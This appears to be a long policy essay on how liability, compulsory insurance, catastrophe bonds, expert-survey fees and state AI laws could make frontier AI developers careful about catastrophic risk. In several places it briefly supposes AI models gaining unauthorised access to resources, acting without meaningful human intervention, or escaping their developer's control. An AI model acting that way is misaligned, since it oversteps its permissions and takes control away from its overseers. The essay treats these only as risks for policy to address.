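Investors could provide some of the money instead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists catastrophe bonds and a developers' mutual among the special instruments that catastrophic AI risk may need. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how they could work for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, which would sell bonds to investors such as hedge funds and keep their money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors interest, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would pay for the damage, and the investors would lose it. Because the money would already be set aside, victims would not have to rely on an insurer being able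 to pay.

The difficult part is defining the "trigger", the event that counts as a catastrophe and releases the money. A court's award of damages would be accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, would release the money faster, but it might do no harm, and a real disaster might happen without it. The money could also be paid out when AI-related losses across the industry exceed a set total. Nobody would then have to prove which company was to blame, but each developer would have less reason to avoid causing losses. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside after a technical failure and paying it out only once a court has confirmed liability.

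The coupon would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would score each developer's safety practices using independent audits and tests of its models. Safer developers would pay less. To show what the bonds might cost, AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors to such an uncertain risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

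If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. That is at most half of California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory.

At the bonds' starting size, a perfect safety score could save a developer at most $10 million a year, which Anthropic earns in less than three hours. AI Frontiers expects the bonds to make extinction less likely too, because the index would reward better safety practices in general. Some of those practices might reduce that risk, but investors, like insurers, would have no financial reason to care whether the index measured extinction risk well.

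Investors might also dislike the timing of their losses. A hurricane rarely affects the stock market much, but an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. It also argues that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could equally avoid the bonds because they found the triggers confusing.

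### A state scheme for losses that nobody can insure

Most plans leave losses above a certain size to the government. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for developers, an industry pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and federally backed reinsurance for rare, extreme ones. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, so the government would pay part of the insurers' largest claims.

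In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government deal with developers directly so that it can influence how careful they are. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join an AI Disaster Insurance Program. The government would promise to cover uninsurable losses, and the developer would pay a fee for each training run based on the estimated risk. For extinction, the promise would be worthless and the fee would be a tax, but the government could still collect it because the developer would pay before training the model.

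A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be. It would estimate how likely each one was by surveying experts regularly, perhaps every year, including experts who work for the developers. It might ask them for the chance that a model trained with a given amount of computing power would cause a particular disaster within a given time.

No one can check such answers against what happens, or at least not soon enough to be useful. Trout therefore proposes to pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. They then earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

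log (actual share giving the answer / share that respondents predicted)

Suppose the question is whether a planned model has more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Respondents predict on average that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Each person who said yes scores log(30/20), or about +0.41, and each person who said no scores log(70/80), or about –0.13. The method also rewards people for accurately predicting the others' answers.

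This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than the group predicts, so she expects to earn the most by saying yes. This holds only if she also expects most other respondents to be honest.

Developers have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate of the risk means a lower fee. Trout would have independent experts make up most of the respondents, and he suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. A developer would then gain nothing directly by understating the danger, but developers could still gain by agreeing to understate it together. To deter this, he would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from running their own surveys of experts shortly beforehand, because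 a respondent who already knew the likely results could rely on them instead of her own opinion.

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honest answers, which may still be wrong. If most experts sincerely misjudged the danger, the fee would be wrong too. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing but says the studies so far agree with the theory.

A second problem is that, under a fee based mainly on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a model of the same size. Trout found the same problem in the old nuclear fees, and he does mention individual fees for developers. For these to reward safety, the survey would have to include questions about each developer's precautions, and the experts would need to know what those precautions were.

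The fees could also be enormous. The median estimate of extinction risk in the 2023 survey was 5%. If a single training run carried one ten-thousandth of that risk, and extinction counted as an $8 quadrillion loss, the fee for the run would be $40 billion. At the illustrative developer's 0.2% risk, it would be $16 trillion, and the run would not happen. Unlike punitive damages, a fee still works when the developer can't afford it, because the developer has to pay before creating the danger. But a legislature unwilling to ban such models would probably not set a fee that had the same effect.

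Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, since developers would otherwise be tempted to free-ride on one another's. Under a method called quadratic financing, developers would choose which projects to support and the government would add to their contributions. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

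If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million and nobody else contributed, the government would add nothing. Government money would therefore go mostly to work that several developers found useful.

The formula would also reward a developer for splitting its $4 million among four supposedly separate contributors. Trout accepts that the scheme would need protection against such fraud and against developers agreeing to support one another's projects. Fake contributors should be fairly easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers. Collusion would be much harder to detect because developers are supposed to cooperate on safety. Five companies might back a project because it is useful or because they have promised to support one another's projects.

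## The views against relying on liability: rules set in advance, and limits on what developers owe

Liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance all try to make developers careful by changing what they expect to pay. Some critics doubt that this can make frontier AI developers careful enough, and want governments to set safety rules before anyone gets hurt. Others think developers face too much liability and want the law to limit what they owe. Both criticisms influenced legislation in 2026, and one Illinois bill proposed a very generous limit on liability in exchange for following a weak version of the safety rules.

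### When rules work better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies know more than officials and accidents are rare enough that courts cost less than inspectors. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued.

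Under liability, a company chooses its own precautions, which is an advantage if it understands the danger best. A frontier developer knows how it trained a model and can rerun its own tests, while a rule requiring a particular test might be out of date within months. But a developer can know its model well without knowing how much damage it could do. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon takes knowledge of weapons programmes, some of it secret, and governments probably have more of that. A regulator could also compare results that developers hide from one another. So neither clearly knows more about the danger overall, and a regulator could learn some of what developers know by requiring them to disclose it.

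Judged by whether the company could pay, liability works well when a trillion-dollar company faces a $1 billion claim. It works much less well for a start-up or a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, and hardly at all for extinction.

A developer could avoid being sued if nobody could trace the harm to its model. Suppose criminals used three companies' models to plan a cyberattack and left few records. If victims had a 25% chance of proving that a particular model contributed, its developer would treat a $1 billion loss as a $250 million one. An attack by a developer's own AI agents should be easier to trace because the developer has logs, though it also controls them.

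Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while regulators have to inspect everyone. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are few companies to inspect. Audits costing ten developers $20 million each per year would be worth the $200 million total if they cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points.

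By these tests, rules are better suited to the largest losses, and liability to smaller ones that victims can trace. In the working-paper version of the article, Shavell (1983) concluded that governments should directly constrain activities that involve significant hazards to health or the environment.

He didn't think governments had to choose one or the other. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither works perfectly alone, because regulators lack information and companies can escape paying, and that using both is generally better. Suppose two developers are about to release models, and a regulator can't tell which model is more dangerous. Basic testing costs each developer $2 million, and further testing costs another $6 million. The testing would prevent these amounts of expected harm:

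| | Basic testing | Further testing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer model | $3 million | $2 million |
| More dangerous model | $20 million | $15 million |

Ideally, both developers would do the basic testing and only the developer of the dangerous model would do the additional testing. A rule requiring both to do all the testing would waste $4 million on the safer model. A rule requiring only basic testing, without liability, would leave the dangerous model undertested, at a net cost of $9 million.

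Suppose there is no rule, but the developers expect to pay for half the harm they do. The developer of the dangerous model would do all the testing. The other developer would do none, because testing would cost it $2 million and save it only $1.5 million. If the law required basic testing and also held developers liable, both would do the right amount.

For extinction-level risk, where liability has almost no force, the rule itself would have to require the further testing.

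### The rules that states have passed

California moved from liability towards disclosure within a year. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

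Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that the audits start in 2028, that state officials enforce the law, and that victims get no new right to sue. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), adds that auditors can see whatever materials they reasonably need and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law.

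That is useful, but each developer still writes its own safety plan, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed its plan even if the plan allowed a dangerous release. Someone who thinks only advance rules can prevent a catastrophe would want a regulator that sets the standard and can stop a model that fails it. The committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks for roughly this. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes, and wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse unsafe releases.

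### Doubts about insurers as regulators

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue against relying on compulsory insurance, with insurers inspecting developers, as a substitute for such a regulator. Citing insurance against cyberattacks as a precedent, they conclude that making developers responsible for any harm may not be the most effective way to promote safety.

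An insurer makes money by keeping its claims below its premiums, and it can do that without preventing any accidents. It can raise its price, lower the policy's limit or exclude the worst risks, all of which are cheaper than finding out which precautions work. Even an insurer that wants to do that research may not be able to profit from it. Suppose it spends $5 million learning how to prevent a common failure in AI agents, and this saves $1 million a year in claims for each customer. If its competitors copy the advice, premiums across the market will fall by about the same amount, and the insurer that paid for the research will be $5 million worse off than the others. The single industry mutual that Trout proposes would avoid this problem.

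If a policy limits the insurer's payout to $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $1 billion or $100 billion of harm.

Insurers counter moral hazard with deductibles, inspections and policy conditions. But these measures may only restore the level of care a company would have taken without insurance. If that level was too low, as it is for a judgment-proof developer, a regulator would want much more care.

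The best reply is that regulators have similar weaknesses. An article from the Cato Institute, condensed from a 2012 law-review paper, argues that government regulators on average know no more than anyone else, and that their pay doesn't depend on their performance. An insurer, by contrast, loses money when it misjudges a risk. There is also some evidence that insurers can spread good practice. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. However, multi-factor authentication works against common attacks, which produce plenty of claims for insurers to learn from, so this example is weak evidence about catastrophes.

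In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by LawAI, an author who works for an AI insurer treats it as an open question whether insurers will reduce harm or merely help policyholders escape liability with legal manoeuvres. A government could avoid depending on the answer by setting minimum precautions in law and letting insurers reward companies that do more, much as the nuclear industry has both a regulator and an insurer that inspects plants. But insurance can't replace liability, because a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has no liability to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report for California, point out that without liability, insurance will probably not make companies bear the cost of their harm.

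### How liability could stop useful work

People who want to limit liability point out that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion to society, but competition holds the developer's profit to $2 billion. The model would also cause an expected $3 billion of harm to third parties. Society would gain $7 billion on average from its release. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model.

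In general, if B is the benefit to society, s the developer's share of it and H the expected harm, society gains from the release whenever B > H. Under full liability, the developer goes ahead only if

s × B > H

In the example, s is 0.2, so the developer would reject any model whose expected harm was more than a fifth of its benefit.

This argument applies to nearly every industry. Carmakers and drug companies also capture only part of what their products are worth, and courts make them pay for accidents anyway. The problem is serious only if the expected harm is large compared with the profit. If the expected harm in this example were $300 million, the developer would release the model despite full liability.

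Smaller companies may have a better complaint, because they need insurance and insurers charge a lot for risks they don't understand. Suppose a start-up expects to make $40 million from an AI tool that has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is only $10 million, so the tool is worth selling. But AI Frontiers assumes that investors in AI catastrophe bonds would want to be paid five to seven times the expected loss. At that rate, full cover would cost the start-up $50 million to $70 million. If its customers or the law required full cover, it would have to abandon the tool.

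Insurers could also refuse to sell the cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is "effectively prohibited". That is a good reason to worry about businesses that use AI, but it doesn't follow that the largest developers need protection, because they can carry much more risk themselves.

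For the largest disasters, bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays. Suppose the $3 billion of expected harm came from a 0.3% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer was worth $200 billion. It would expect to lose only $600 million, so it would release the model for its $2 billion profit. But it would also release an equally risky model that earned it $1 billion and was worth $2.5 billion to society, even though society would expect a net loss of $500 million. Full liability is therefore most likely to stop useful work when the developer could pay for the harm. A developer that couldn't pay may do too much dangerous work even if the law doesn't limit its liability.

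Some opponents of heavy regulation don't want to limit what developers owe yet either. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a federal transparency law and a three-year period in which states could not pass certain kinds of AI laws. Victims would still seek compensation under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The piece predicts that this will work well for at least the next few years, but suggests that a healthy AI industry may eventually need profound changes to liability.

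### Illinois and California

The broadest proposed limit on developers' liability was SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which came before the Illinois legislature in February 2026. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

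To qualify, a developer generally had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a transparency report. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds and security, among other things, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer that qualified would still have been liable for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly, but not through ordinary carelessness.

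The protection would have started abruptly. If a model acting on its own injured 90 people and caused each of them $1 million of harm, the developer could owe $90 million. If it injured 150 people, a developer that had met the conditions would owe nothing. That developer would have had no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that limited the injuries to 90 people instead of 150, though hardly any developer would deliberately let an accident grow.

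The bill would also have protected the companies that needed protection least. It covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing or more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so it probably wouldn't have protected the start-up with the $40 million tool. It would have freed a developer worth $1.3 trillion from liability for disasters costing between $1 billion and the developer's whole value, the range where liability gives it the most reason to take care.

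Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill never left committee and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Both companies supported SB 315, the audit law that Illinois passed instead.

California considered a narrower form of protection and then dropped most of it. An early version of SB 813 could have given a developer a legal presumption in its favor in civil suits if its model had passed a private certification, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). The version Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 makes audits voluntary, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the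 case. The developer can therefore cite the audit, but the victim can still argue that the auditor missed the fault.

Connecticut passed something similar in the spring. Weil describes a pilot scheme in which up to five private organisations could certify AI companies, and a certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. He objects that developers would typically choose and pay the certifiers, giving the certifiers a reason to be lenient. California's law forbids payments that depend on an audit's result, but a lenient auditor could still expect more repeat business than a strict one. The more a certificate helps in court, the more developers will want an auditor who is likely to grant it.

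### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly pitched a federal bill to lawmakers. According to a Reuters account of that report, carried by CNA as *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, which are California's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to block a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The bill would also override some state laws.

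Anthropic denies that its draft bill is a liability shield. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft preserves state common law on liability and that its threshold "does not absolve companies of liability". Victims could apparently still claim damages, unlike under the Illinois immunity bill.

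But the draft might restrict a different legal remedy, the injunction, in which a court orders someone to stop. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who thinks the draft would prevent states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development or use. This matters a great deal for extinction-level risk, because an order to stop might prevent the disaster, while damages would come too late. Eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for an order against further testing of advanced models without adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, the draft would keep damages as a remedy but weaken injunctions. Cimino says Anthropic plans to revise the wording on state powers.

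Anthropic has reasons to fear a broad power to stop models. CNA reports that the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. He accepts that narrower emergency powers might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The potential for misuse is a serious objection to advance rules in general, because an agency that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a model because the government dislikes its developer. Court review reduces that danger, but if the government must prove too much first, the order may come too late to prevent the harm.

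Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disagreed with the critics of liability. On 15 September 2026 he told a House committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him a week later as telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

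The companies' requests varied more than Bessent suggested. FedScoop notes that OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill, while Amodei asked in his September essay for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". That sounds more like permission for competitors to discuss safety than protection from victims' claims. Bessent's argument for liability is fairly convincing for harm that a developer could pay for and victims could trace, but not for extinction.

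### What each kind of limit does to care

A law can give developers immunity, so that they owe nothing for the harm it covers, or cap the damages they owe at a fixed sum. It can combine a cap with compulsory insurance, as the American nuclear scheme does. It can also give a defence to developers who follow a set standard, so that they owe nothing and the rest owe full damages.

Suppose a developer has a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a precaution would halve it. The precaution is worth $100 million a year to society. The table shows how much it would save the developer in expected damages or premiums. The figures assume that insurers can see whether the developer has taken the precaution, and that the cap is $20 billion, about the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover.

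| Legal rule | Developer worth $1.3 trillion | Developer worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $100 million | $2 million |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap | $20 million | $2 million |
| Cap with compulsory insurance up to the cap | $20 million | $20 million |
| Defence, if the standard requires the precaution | $200 million | $4 million |
| Defence, if the standard omits it and the developer meets the standard | Nothing | Nothing |

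The cap makes the large developer less careful. If the precaution cost $50 million, that developer would take it under full liability but not under the cap. The cap makes no difference to the small developer, which would go bankrupt long before reaching it. Compulsory insurance multiplies the small developer's incentive by ten but doesn't change the incentive of the large one, which could already pay $20 billion itself. A cap with compulsory insurance therefore serves the public much better when developers are small than when they are worth trillions. The small developer would also have to pay a $40 million annual premium before it took the precaution, and some companies would close instead.

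The defence gives the large developer the strongest incentive to take the precaution, because doing so removes its whole expected liability of $200 million, as due care does under negligence law. A standard that officials publish in advance is more predictable than a court's judgment after an accident, but a developer that meets it has no financial reason to do more, even if it discovers a danger the officials missed. If the developer writes the standard itself, as it largely could under the Illinois immunity bill, the defence is hardly different from immunity.

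These limits make almost no difference to extinction-level risk. A safety standard could still reduce that risk, but only if a regulator or court could enforce the standard before the developer trained or released the model.

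## Whether insurers can price and carry catastrophic AI losses

Compulsory insurance can make developers more careful only if insurers can set a sensible premium for a catastrophe and then pay the claims. They do both easily for losses that are frequent, limited in size and independent of one another, such as car crashes. Catastrophic AI losses would be rare and very large, and a single fault could cause thousands of losses at once.

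### Why a shared cause is so expensive to insure

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, the actual cost will usually fall within about $10 million of that. Leaving aside its running costs, the insurer could charge each policyholder $13,000 a year and almost never run short.

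If every loss instead had the same cause, such as a fault in an AI model that all the policyholders use, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and owe $10 billion in the other year. The expected cost would still be $100 million a year, but premiums close to that amount would not cover the $10 billion when it came due.

Most real risks lie somewhere between these two cases. If n policyholders each have a chance p of losing L, and ρ is the correlation between any two policyholders' losses, the standard deviation of total claims (roughly, how far they typically are from the average) is

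L × √( n × p × (1 – p) × [1 + (n – 1) × ρ] )

For the 10,000 policyholders, this gives:

| Correlation between losses | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $100 million | $10 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 (one shared cause) | $100 million | $1 billion |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between losses makes an insurer's total claims ten times as uncertain as they would be if the losses were independent. Insurers usually make claims more predictable by selling more policies, but this hardly helps once losses are correlated. If the losses share a single cause, selling more policies only increases the total loss in a bad year.

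The insurer needs about $10 billion of capital to be sure it can pay $10 billion in claims. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $800 million a year on top of the $100 million of expected claims. Each policyholder would pay $90,000 a year for $1 million of cover, nine times the expected loss. The insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to back other risks, such as hurricanes, that are unlikely to strike in the same year. This no longer works if the AI loss is so large that paying it would leave too little for hurricane claims.

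Insurers face other problems besides correlated losses. They often assess new risks against nine criteria published in 1982 by Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re. These include the largest possible loss, how often losses happen, whether buyers would pay an adequate premium, and whether the insurer knows enough about the buyer. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the criteria to generative AI. CSIS reports that AI clearly failed three, had trouble with five and passed one. It failed on the largest possible loss and on insurers' knowledge of how their customers use AI. CSIS describes the third failure as loss frequency in one place and the average size of a loss in another.

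Insurers admit that they know little about AI risk. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and concluded that most of their answers rested on opinion rather than data.

### Exclusions, silent cover and small limits

About 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on standard wording from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. In July 2025, ISO published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from their policies, and the forms for general liability took effect in January 2026. The broadest form removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for the advertising claims, which include defamation.

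The forms are optional. An insurer normally files them with state regulators and then decides which policies to attach them to. They were part of a larger update that also included new exclusions for assault, human trafficking and punitive damages (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). If a developer's policy excluded punitive damages, the developer would have to pay any award under Weil's proposal from its own assets.

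The most widely quoted measure of the insurers' retreat is a count of 2,369 exclusions, which Bloomberg Law describes as filings for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Trades Coverage, the insurance seller that produced the count, describes it differently. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records in 49 states and the District of Columbia up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. The records covered several kinds of policy, including general liability, umbrella and professional errors. An insurer that filed one form in 30 states would presumably appear 30 times, so the count doesn't show how many insurers are involved.

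Many insurers have secured the right to stop covering AI but have yet to use it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and repeats a report that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April. These figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. Carrier Management (2026) describes insurers filing "to be able to use" the exclusion forms, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

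The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is currently under silent cover, Hindustan Times reports. Insurers have mostly not charged for this risk. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks.

Insurers that sell AI-specific cover offer fairly small amounts. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, one-twentieth of California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage. Its subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026, for accidents such as a flooded kitchen caused by a chatbot's installation guide.

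Marsh, the biggest insurance broker, objected to AI exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who heads its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would create uncertainty and disputes. If an insurer imposes an AI exclusion, Marsh will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. Jaymin Kim, its specialist in emerging technology, argues that AI is a new way of causing familiar kinds of harm, not a separate kind of risk, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. Marsh's opposition is unsurprising because it represents buyers, but it gives insurers that want Marsh's business a commercial reason not to exclude AI.

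An exclusion can make a solvent company more careful because the company has to pay for the whole loss itself, which removes the moral hazard that insurance creates. But the insurer also loses its reason to inspect the company or set conditions.

Most of the businesses affected by the exclusions use AI rather than develop it. They might respond by demanding safer models or better contracts. But CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because there are so few developers to choose from. The exclusions therefore put only weak, indirect pressure on frontier developers.

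### What the developers carry themselves

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought roughly $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that develop frontier models.

OpenAI was considering self-insurance, drawing on roughly $60 billion from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. They would still be relying on their own money unless the captives bought reinsurance.

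A developer may find even a small policy useful. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist cover to the major AI companies partly to help them reassure regulators and investors. The insurer often tests the model before setting a price, so the policy shows that an outsider examined the risk and accepted some of it. That is modest evidence about ordinary errors, but not about faults that could cost far more than the policy's limit.

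Insurance might also affect executives personally, because directors-and-officers cover protects them if they are sued over how they ran the company. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might refuse to pay if the company had reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage reports.

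Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its existing insurance might not cover all its liability for misuse of its models by others, for the models' own behaviour or for their use in high-risk settings. It said the insurance industry as a whole might lack the expertise and capacity to provide enough cover for a catastrophic incident, CBS News reports. It also said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to National Law Review.

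A company has good reason to include every plausible warning in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over a risk it left out. Anthropic's warning also gives no dollar figure, and whether it is right depends on the size of the loss. Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the industry could certainly pay $1 billion for an AI accident, although no insurer now seems willing to promise a frontier developer that much. The warning is almost certainly correct for a $1 trillion disaster.

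### What insurers say they are afraid of

Insurers that want to exclude AI mainly point to lawsuits. AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and told the Illinois regulator that claims would probably increase. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes two of the cases that insurers cite. One involves Air Canada's chatbot. In the other, the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million because Google's AI search summaries falsely stated that a state attorney general was suing the company. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* also presents the ISO forms as a response to growing risks, and reports at least 11 major American lawsuits under way over matters such as copyright and harmful chatbot conversations.

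Testudo, an AI insurer, calculates that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so large partly because there were very few such lawsuits in 2021.

Insurers also fear a failure that affects many customers at once. Kalinich said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from a single AI provider's mistake. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that even an ordinary chatbot mistake may reach thousands of customers before anyone notices, whereas an employee's bad email reaches one.

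Extinction is not among the reasons insurers have reportedly given for excluding AI from their policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI is broad enough to include extinction, but insurers have no financial reason to exclude a loss that would leave nobody to make a claim.

Insurers' AI exclusions are poor evidence that extinction-level risk puts financial pressure on anyone. They are better evidence about smaller catastrophes, since 10,000 claims of $1 million each would cost $10 billion. But insurers and brokers mostly give examples of ordinary errors repeated many times, such as a wrong medical diagnosis or a biased hiring tool. They rarely mention a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

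### Nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks

Trout reviews four cases in which insurers faced a new kind of catastrophe, and concludes that they usually price a catastrophe well if they know they are exposed to it, even when they are very unsure of the odds. They do badly when it never occurred to them that they might have to pay.

Nuclear power is Trout's best example of insurers' success. In 1981, Paul Chernick and colleagues calculated from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's 1975 Rasmussen report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, based on actual events at plants, which found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

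The accident risk estimate drawn from nuclear insurers' premiums is impressive, but premiums also include profit and a charge for uncertainty, so it may overstate the risk insurers believed in. At the estimated rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, and American plants have had far fewer since Three Mile Island. The estimate probably suits early reactors better than later ones. Insurers also capped their potential losses. After inflation, the most they will cover at a nuclear site has barely risen since 1957.

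Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers failing to price and carry a catastrophic risk. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 2001 attacks did about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers covered $32.5 billion, more than they had for any previous event. They quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), under which the federal government pays most of the insured losses above a certain level. Britain had set up a similar scheme in 1993, after bombings by the Provisional Irish Republican Army drove reinsurers out of the market.

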